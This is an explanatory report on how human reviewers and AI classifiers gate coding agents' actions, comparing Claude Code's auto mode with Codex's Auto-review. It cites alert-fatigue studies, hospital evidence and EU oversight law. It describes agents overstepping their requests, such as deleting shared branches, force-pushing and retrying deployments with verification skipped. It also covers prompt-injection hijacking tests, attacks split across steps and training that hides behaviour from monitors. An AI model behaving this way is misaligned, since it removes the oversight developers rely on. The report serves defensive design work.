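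The testers would have added little to the check. They refused only six of the 116 commands that it allowed. A system that blocked a command when either the tester or the check rejected it would have blocked 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

With an escalation trigger, the check usually flags a command and a person makes the final decision. If the testers had answered as they did in the study, that system would have stopped only the 137 commands in the top left cell, or 13%. People might take more care if the prompt showed that a check had flagged the command, and they would see far fewer prompts. The study didn't test either change, but it does show that a trigger can fire on the right case and still fail because the reviewer approves it.

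Testers who met a dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who met it after 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even the early testers approved the command about five times in six. If everyone had done as well as the early testers, the overall block rate would have risen from 13.6% to 17%.

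The testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose customers' data is at risk may read a command more carefully than someone whose test environment will be thrown away. But the testers knew someone was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also sells the alternative, and it published the result in an announcement of the feature. It did not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

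The decline over a session is less certain than the overall result. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, or how many testers had seen 50 prompts by then. Testers who got that far may have clicked faster than the others, or their tasks may have needed more commands. A better test would give everyone the same task and vary only when the command appears. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%.

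### What users approve at work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That figure doesn't show whether users read the prompts, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

A more informative comparison comes from the same product. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse the agent when they have a reason. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to build, and the user probably has an opinion about that. Users may have rejected many of these plans only because they wanted a different design, so the 39% doesn't prove that people spot danger better in a plan than in a command.

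Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automatic check.

These users were doing real work, which partly answers the objection about the testers. But users choose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest tasks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

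### Alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have studied the same problem for much longer. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug or that the dose is too high. The doctor can accept or override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%.

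Many of those overrides were good decisions. Where experts later checked the patients' records, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug safely before. In one study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Experts judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A company that tracked only how often its reviewers dismiss alerts would miss this difference.

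The best evidence on how the number of alerts affects reviewers comes from *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). In the study, 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year.

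If the extra reminders caused that drop, adding more would eventually reduce the total number clinicians accept. Suppose a clinician accepts 40% of reminders when there is one per visit.

| Reminders per visit | Chance of accepting each | Reminders accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.48 |

The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit, which is already close to the peak. The study was observational, so clinicians who received many reminders may have differed in other ways, although the researchers adjusted for how many conditions the clinicians' patients had.

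Contrary to the usual picture of fatigue, clinicians in the same study who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of new reminders did not decline over the following months. The trouble seems to come from repetition and from many alerts at once, rather than from a large workload as such. An agent that sends a reviewer 60 similar commands in one afternoon creates both conditions.

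### Why people miss what they rarely see

Most alerts are also irrelevant, which affects how people respond to the few that matter. At one hospital, experts checked 382 medication alerts and found only 7.3% clinically relevant, according to *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*. The study sampled alerts that doctors often overrode, so this figure overstates the problem for the hospital as a whole. Still, a reviewer who finds that 13 in 14 alerts don't matter has reason to expect that the next one won't either.

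Psychologists have measured the effect of that expectation. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell a target from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not reliably differ from novices. The effect was larger when people learned after each answer whether they were right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that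 there had been nothing to find.

Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%, and all involved searching images rather than reading commands. Still, the finding suggests that teaching reviewers to recognise dangerous commands may help less than showing them such commands more often.

A more selective trigger could lead reviewers to stop more of the cases that need a human, even though it catches fewer of them itself. The trigger in the first example caught 90 of the 100 daily cases that needed a human, but it sent reviewers 10,089 cases a day, and fewer than 1% of those needed review. If reviewers missed 30% of the 90, they would stop 63. Suppose a stricter trigger catches only 75 of the 100 but sends reviewers only 150 cases a day, half of which need review. If reviewers then miss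 7% of the 75, they stop about 70.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan built a simulation of the same tradeoff, using the 125 coding-agent actions described earlier. The chance that the simulated reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly depends on ℓ, the number of cases reviewed so far:

$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\times\max(0,\ell-C)\bigr)$$

The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C cases. After that, reliability drops by 0.02 with each case until it reaches 0.2. If C = 25, reliability is 0.98 at the 26th case, 0.5 at the 50th and 0.2 from the 65th onwards.

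A dangerous action can get through because the trigger never escalated it or because a tired reviewer approved it. Escalating more cases reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second.

| Cases before the reviewer tires (C) | Best share of cases to escalate | Dangerous acts let through at that share | Dangerous acts let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
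| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this curve's capacity, slope and floor without observing real reviewers, and the conclusion that escalating everything is worse follows from those choices. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study of real people. The simulated reviewer also never recovers by taking a break.

Anthropic's experiment supports the direction of the curve in Turan's simulation but not its level. Anthropic's testers blocked only 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh, which is below the minimum Turan set for an exhausted reviewer. The two results are not directly comparable, because about two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, while each tester saw only one dangerous command. Still, a designer who relied on the simulation would probably expect too much of a fresh reviewer.

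The order of the queue also matters. Turan's set contains 83 dangerous actions. If a reviewer with a capacity of 25 saw all of those first, the formula implies that about 37% would get through even with everything escalated, compared with 42% at the best escalation rate. Turan's risk score was not good enough to sort the actions this way, but even a rough score could help if it moved the worst cases to the start of the day.

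### Designing the reviewer's task

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes many ways to help people oversee agents, including breaks, rotation between tasks and exercises without AI. Most are proposals that draw on research in other fields, and the evidence for the five remedies below varies a good deal.

#### Limiting cases per reviewer

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum caseload. The drop after 50 prompts in Anthropic's study supports a limit, as does a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*. In the hospital study, which relied partly on self-reports, nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. Neither study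 tested a limit directly.

Ancker and colleagues' results suggest limiting the number of requests in one sitting, since the number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference. But a limit can't do much alone. Even if it had kept all of Anthropic's testers as alert as they were at the start, they would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

Cutting repeated approval requests may be more useful, because it hides nothing new from the reviewer. If a developer has approved a test command on a certain folder, the software can allow that exact command there for the rest of the session. The rule has to stay narrow, because permission to run any Python script would cover almost anything the agent might do.

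#### Batching

An agent can also finish a group of related steps and present them for one decision. The closest evidence for this approach is that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual commands. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a participant described dismissing an alert that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because it interrupted a different task. They wanted a single message when all of a patient's blood tests were back.

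Batching helps only if it turns many questions into one. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders when several came in the same visit, so a screen listing 30 separate commands could be worse than 30 prompts. A dangerous command could also go unnoticed in the middle of the list. A better screen would summarise the 29 changes the developer can undo and ask separately about the one permanent deletion.

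Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. The software therefore has to compare each step with the approved plan and request approval again if the agent departs from it.

#### Asking for a judgement first

People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest having reviewers record a view before the system shows its recommendation. This is easy to arrange for a loan application, where an analyst can read the file and decide before seeing the recommendation.

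It's harder with an approval prompt, because the proposed command is itself the agent's recommendation. The software could instead hide the agent's justification and ask, "What will this command change?" A developer who can't answer learns that the prompt doesn't contain enough information to approve the command.

Making reviewers wait without also asking them a question may achieve little. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried to stop people from missing rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms. Planting test cases in real review queues applies a similar idea.

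None of this research measured how many dangerous commands a judgement-first prompt would stop. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. If the prompt adds a minute to each review, using it 100 times a day would add an hour and 40 minutes, so it makes sense only for the few acts that could do serious damage.

#### A case file

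Many approval prompts don't tell the reviewer what is at stake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

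A useful case file for that command would list the files it will change or delete, state whether a backup exists, and explain what happens if the reviewer refuses. It would also give the reason the system stopped, such as "this script deletes files outside the project folder". The reason tells the reviewer where to look and may counter the expectation that nothing is wrong. This effect will probably wear off if most warnings are false.

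The agent shouldn't write the file alone, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did or why. Software can establish some of the facts, for instance by running the script on an isolated copy and listing what changed. The file should also be short. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations, especially fluent ones, can increase trust without improving judgement.

The incident reports show that poor prompts contribute to harm, but not how many bad approvals a better prompt would prevent. A company could find out by having two groups of reviewers judge the same commands, one with the case file and the other with only the command.

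#### A default when nobody answers

The least attentive reviewer approves the most decisions if silence counts as approval, but usually only causes delays if silence counts as refusal. No experiment here compares the two rules for AI agents. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where "hard-stop" alerts prevent a doctor from simply carrying on. Poly and colleagues cite findings that such alerts may reduce inappropriate overrides, but warn hospitals to use them judiciously.

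Refusal isn't always the safe choice. Suppose an agent discovers a stolen password at 3 a.m. and asks to disable it. Waiting until morning could be far worse than locking out a legitimate user for a few hours. Stopping can also do damage if the agent is halfway through moving records between two databases.

The designer therefore has to choose a default for each type of action in advance. If no one answers, the agent could disable the password, which an administrator can restore, but would wait before deleting the account. For the database move, the default might be to finish copying the current record, leave the old database in use and then pause. Someone should test that procedure before an agent has to use it.

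### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for the AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

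- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

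These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Systems on the market before those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

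The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only the standard on quality management had appeared and the rest were still in development. Companies can therefore read what overseers must be able to do, but have no official standard for showing that their overseers can do it.

Article 14 sets no maximum caseload and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Claude Code's permission prompts let a user see a command, refuse it and stop the agent, so they would satisfy several items on the list. Yet the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. (A coding agent would not normally count as high-risk, so the comparison is only an illustration.)

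*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. If people rarely pressed a system's stop button, an experiment would reveal this, while a checklist would confirm only that the button exists.

The rule requiring two people would help less than it seems to if both were inattentive. If each independently caught 13.6% of errors, together they would catch about 25%. They would catch fewer if they tended to miss the same errors, or if each relied on the other to look carefully. Having two people search together did not help in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, but the Act requires separate checks, which may work better.

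### Whether agents erode the skills of their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem will get worse, because overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. A developer can judge a risky database change because they have made many such changes and seen some go wrong. Once an agent makes the changes, the developer gets less practice and follows the details less closely. The agent handles the ordinary cases, so the developer steps in only for the rare and difficult ones, with less skill than before. Bainbridge described this problem among operators of automated systems in 1983 and called it an irony of automation.

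A tired reviewer may approve a plan because it reads well. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work when training AI models, later models may learn to write plans that are easy to approve, which would make careless approval even more likely.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence that it applies to agents is weak. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own accounts of losing concentration, studies of people who relied too much on AI answers, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They present the training loop as a possibility rather than an observed effect. Much stronger evidence would be a study showing that the same reviewers catch fewer of an agent's errors after a year of using it.

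Experienced users may oversee agents differently, and perhaps better. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong, which could be a better use of their skill than approving another harmless command. Caruso and colleagues also found that professionals miss rare targets much as novices do, which suggests that skill offers little protection in long runs of routine approvals.

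However, more interruptions don't prove better oversight. The users may have stopped the agent because they changed their minds, or may have been unusually capable from the start. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the comparison with earlier tools that people learned to use well. Someone using a search engine assesses the page it returns, while someone using an agent has to decide whether to authorize an action, often in the middle of a long plan.

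Their argument is most convincing for the cases that remain after software has blocked the obvious dangers. Deciding whether an unusual migration will corrupt customer records takes knowledge of databases, and a company will need someone who still has it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. A developer who approves database changes could make one by hand each month and restore a backup in a test environment. This would take a few hours and show the company whether anyone on its staff can still recover a database without the agent.

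## A two-stage trigger in use: Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic responded to careless approvals by taking most approval decisions away from the developer. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, decides whether a proposed action may run. The developer has to step in only if the classifier repeatedly blocks the agent.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026. By then, agents inside the company had deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database.

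### One command, from proposal to block

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code, and it may exist on the developer's machine, on the team's server or on both. The agent first reads the project's files, which it can do without a check because reading can't change anything. It then corrects a list of branches in the project's documentation. Edits inside the project folder also run unchecked, because the developer can review them later through version control.

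Next, the agent proposes a command that deletes a batch of branches from the team's server. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder all go to the classifier. In its first stage, the classifier is instructed to "err on the side of blocking" and gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning. If it doesn't flag the command, the command runs.

If the first stage flags the command, the same model rereads the material and reasons step by step. It compares the command with more than twenty rules, such as one against changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. It then checks whether an exception applies and whether the user authorised this particular act. Here the deletion is irreversible, and the developer's vague request may have referred only to the branches on their own machine, so the classifier should block the command.

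The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad command, and the outputs because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the classifier worse at detecting overreach. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages along with the explanations and outputs, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

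The drawback is that the classifier lacks context. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job in a list or made up its number.

### The error rates in counts

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

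| Test | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 10,000 ordinary actions | about 850 | about 40 |
| Misses in 52 real cases of overreach | 3 or 4 (6.6%) | about 9 (17%) |
| Misses in 1,000 attempted data leaks | 18 | 57 |

The second check removes about 810 false alarms, but it also releases some commands that the first check rightly stopped. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 actions overstep. The first check alone would block roughly 860 actions, about 9 of which overstep, a precision of 1%. Both checks together would block 48, about 8 of which overstep, a precision of 17%.

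The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, 9 of them misses, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also come only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may miss more often.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of permission as sufficient. When one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch. Such errors concern authority, as when a charity's agent pays a grant that the trustees had reserved for their own approval. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

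### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue without trying to get around the block. In the example, it could delete only the old branches on the developer's machine, or ask which ones the developer meant. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the developer has to approve actions by hand.

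A false alarm therefore usually causes a retry instead of an interruption. For a $100 error, replacing a $5 review with a retry that uses 10 cents of computing raises the confidence threshold from 95% to 99.9%, so a system that blocks and retries can reasonably block actions that are much less likely to be wrong. But some blocks do much more harm than causing a retry, because there may be no safer way to do what the user wanted.

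The limit of 20 is still one reason to keep false alarms rare. With the first check alone, an agent doing ordinary work would reach 20 false alarms after about 235 actions, compared with about 5,000 with both checks. At a rate of 0.4%, three false alarms in a row would almost never happen by chance, so a run of blocks suggests a persistent problem. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, the usual cause is that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems.

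The rule for calling a person counts blocks regardless of their severity. An agent that tries once to delete a production database can carry on with other work after the block. The developer gets a notification but doesn't have to respond, and may never ask why the agent tried. Yet three blocked requests to a harmless website return the session to manual approval. A company designing its own system could add a condition that calls someone immediately after any blocked attempt on production data.

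If the classifier wrongly allows an action, nobody reviews it before it takes effect. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt depends on them. Claude is therefore less likely to ask for help with a vague request, and vague requests are where the classifier most often misjudges permission.

In unattended runs, there may be no person to call. In the March design, such a run ended when it reached either limit. By November, according to the documentation, Claude would skip the blocked action and keep working. This change affects only unattended runs where someone has selected auto mode, because it isn't the default for them. In those runs, a block still prevents the individual action, but repeated blocks no longer stop an agent that keeps trying.

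A developer who is present can clear many blocks by giving permission in the conversation. The message has to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough unless it also names the branch. The developer can also forbid actions. If they write "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes, but the software may later drop that message when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule in the settings for anything that must never happen.

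### Tests on harder cases

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old files, with forbidden targets placed close to permitted ones. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that went beyond the request (115 of 142).

The classifier never received 51 of those 115 actions. For example, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the file that listed them, and the classifier doesn't check edits inside the project folder. Of the actions it did check, the classifier allowed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (32%).

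Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results directly with the 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Still, false alarms were about 80 times as common in their test as in Anthropic's ordinary traffic, which shows how much error rates depend on the work. A company therefore can't assume the published rates will hold for its own agents.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shall We Approve?* that auto mode reduced harm only modestly. They gave an agent 682 coding tasks in which an obvious way of doing the job, or an instruction planted in a file, could cause harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions ran in different programs, and neither the agent nor the classifier was an Anthropic model.

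Wu and colleagues attribute many of the misses to what the classifier can't observe. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a project can define it to delete the source code. When they replaced the classifier with a system that first ran each command in an isolated copy and examined the result, harm in Claude Code fell to 10.0%.

Another test found that auto mode rarely blocks legitimate actions. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five permission systems on actions that an assistant might take in banking, travel and office tasks. Auto mode refused between 4 and 8 of the 316 actions that the tasks entitled the agent to take, while the other four refused between 17 and 102. But auto mode also allowed 30% of the actions that the tasks didn't need, weighted by potential harm, compared with 8% to 11% for the others. These tasks are quite different from the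 coding work for which Anthropic designed the classifier.

More information can reduce the classifier's misses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had no access to, the improved version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither rate predicts how often the classifier fails in ordinary use. Later security tests have found more ways to get harmful actions past the check.

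### Results in real use

In the production figures described earlier, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions with auto mode, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. The difference persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

However, users choose their own mode, and some reserve manual approval for dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and verifies each step by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will include more production accidents even if people review them well.

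The percentages also cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Suppose the systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. At the reported rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so either mode could be worse overall.

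The customer stories don't settle the question. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is working. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Gusto would need to check how many of the blocked actions were dangerous. Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which measures convenience rather than safety.

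Random assignment would give a much better answer. Anthropic could start some sessions in auto mode and others in manual mode, then compare serious harm between the two sets, including sessions whose users later switched modes. The staggered rollout allows a weaker test, because individual subscribers got the new default before large companies did. Anthropic could compare how harm per session changed in each group over those weeks.

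### From opt-in to default

In its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic offered auto mode as an experimental option for users on its Team plan and advised them to use it in isolated environments. On 14 August, Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Organisations with special settings for health data still start in manual mode.

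The best argument for the change is that many developers had already stopped reviewing commands. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had switched them off at least once or told the software to stop asking about a shell command. Auto mode gives these users a check they didn't have. Anthropic acknowledged in March that for someone who carefully reviews every action, the switch is "arguably a regression". Judging by the 1,053 testers described earlier, few people seem to review actions that carefully.

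Auto mode is the default, so a developer who never opens the settings will use it even for high-stakes production changes, which Anthropic advises reviewing by hand. A team can enforce that advice with "ask" rules, which require a person's approval for listed commands even in auto mode. The team can list only the riskiest commands and leave the rest to the classifier. According to Vorwerck, a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health made a similar exception by configuring auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

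### How OpenAI's Codex compares

OpenAI introduced a similar feature, Auto-review, in its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where it can edit the project's files and run local commands but can't reach the network by default. A second agent reviews an action only when Codex asks to go beyond those limits.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

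The table compares the two designs, using OpenAI's *Auto-review* for Codex.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that run without review | Reading files and editing inside the project | Anything the sandbox allows, including local commands |
| Main evidence the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's commands | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and command outputs |
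| Blocks that halt automatic approval | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| How a user can overrule a block | Name the exact act, though some blocks stay in place | Approve one retry, which the reviewer can still refuse |

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Codex's reviewer can read the output of earlier commands. It could therefore check whether a job belonged to the user, but an attacker's text in that output could mislead it. OpenAI reports that its reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial overreach cases. Anthropic's classifier missed 17%, but those were real cases, so the lower rate doesn't show that Codex's reviewer is better.

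The different limits matter most in long sessions. If the reviewer blocks every sixth request, Claude Code will escalate to the developer by the 120th. Codex will continue, because no run of 50 reviews will contain ten refusals. On the other hand, Codex won't interrupt a long session just because occasional false alarms have added up.

Codex's sandbox can stop a deletion command from reaching a cloud provider without relying on a model to recognise the danger. The agent would have to ask to use the network, and the reviewer would judge the request. But the reviewer never sees a local command that destroys unsaved work inside the project, whereas Claude Code sends such commands to its classifier. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms they tested would not have reached its reviewer.

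Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare both agents directly by trying to hijack them with instructions hidden in the material they read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about such attacks, wants more independent confirmation.

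The test results reflect the underlying models more than the reviewers. With no permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, and it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

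## Making AI triggers harder to evade

The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test came from outsiders, but users and agents also get past triggers, usually without meaning harm. These groups evade triggers for different reasons, so a defence that stops one may not stop another.

### Who gets past a trigger

Outsiders who want a harmful act to go through may split it into requests that each look harmless, much as some bank customers split cash deposits to avoid reporting rules, or bury it in routine work. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that they can also spread the requests across several tools and agents, so that none of them receives every request.

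Users want fewer interruptions. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written a standing permission for shell commands. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed everything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a script can do almost anything a command can. The share of users with a standing permission was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off altogether.

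Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts, but some outside evidence supports them. UpGuard, a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code permission files that developers had posted on GitHub. It found that developers let the agent download content and read, write and delete files without asking. Developers who post their settings publicly may be less careful than others, and some may run the agent in an isolated environment where a mistake does little damage.

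The AI system may also avoid a check because escalation delays its task. Anthropic describes an agent that, after its deployment failed a preliminary check, tried again with an option that skips verification. This doesn't show that the agent intended to deceive anyone, but rewarding agents for finishing tasks could strengthen the habit. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) found that training a model against a monitor can remove the signs the monitor detects while the behaviour continues. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training can partly reverse such concealment.

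### Why people switch off an irritating trigger

A prompt takes a few seconds of the user's time now, while the accident it might prevent is rare and may harm someone else. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day at ten seconds each spends about 17 minutes on them, and can save most of that time by writing one broad rule that approves actions automatically. Users can also turn off prompts from within the prompt itself. According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command permanently stops prompts for that command in that project.

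False alarms can lead to missed dangerous commands, because annoyed users switch the trigger off. Suppose a strict trigger catches 90% of dangerous commands while it is on, but its false alarms lead half its users to switch it off. If all users' agents propose the same number of dangerous commands, the trigger catches only 45% of them. A milder trigger that catches 70%, and that a tenth of users switch off, catches 63%. A company that tested only the people who kept the strict trigger on would measure 90% and choose it, even though the milder trigger catches more dangerous commands across all users.

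### Judging a chain of steps as one act

A trigger that checks one step at a time can let every step of a harmful plan through. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode therefore treats a chain of joined commands as a single action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what the script does.

Work that an agent hands to a sub-agent needs its own check. The main agent's instructions appear where a user's request normally would, so everything the sub-agent does looks authorised. Auto mode checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It checks again when the sub-agent finishes, reviewing everything the sub-agent did in case something the sub-agent read had hijacked it. This second check can only attach a warning to the results, because the sub-agent has already acted.

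Judging longer chains takes time and computing and is hard to do well, and one doubtful step can delay the harmless steps joined to it. *StepGuard* (2026) analysed the errors of a guard that inspects each of an agent's actions before it runs. Of the guard's 268 misses, 17.5% involved risk that spread over several steps. Of its 307 false alarms, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, so making the guard more suspicious of those tools would have made its most common mistake more frequent.

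The guard also has to step in at the right time. If it waits for proof, the harm may already have happened, but if it stops the first odd request, it will stop many honest people. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* gives no credit for a flag that comes too early or after the harm. Instead of only passing or blocking actions, *DreamGuard* (2026) can also hold them when the evidence is uncertain or risk has built up over the session.

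### Adding up amounts and risks

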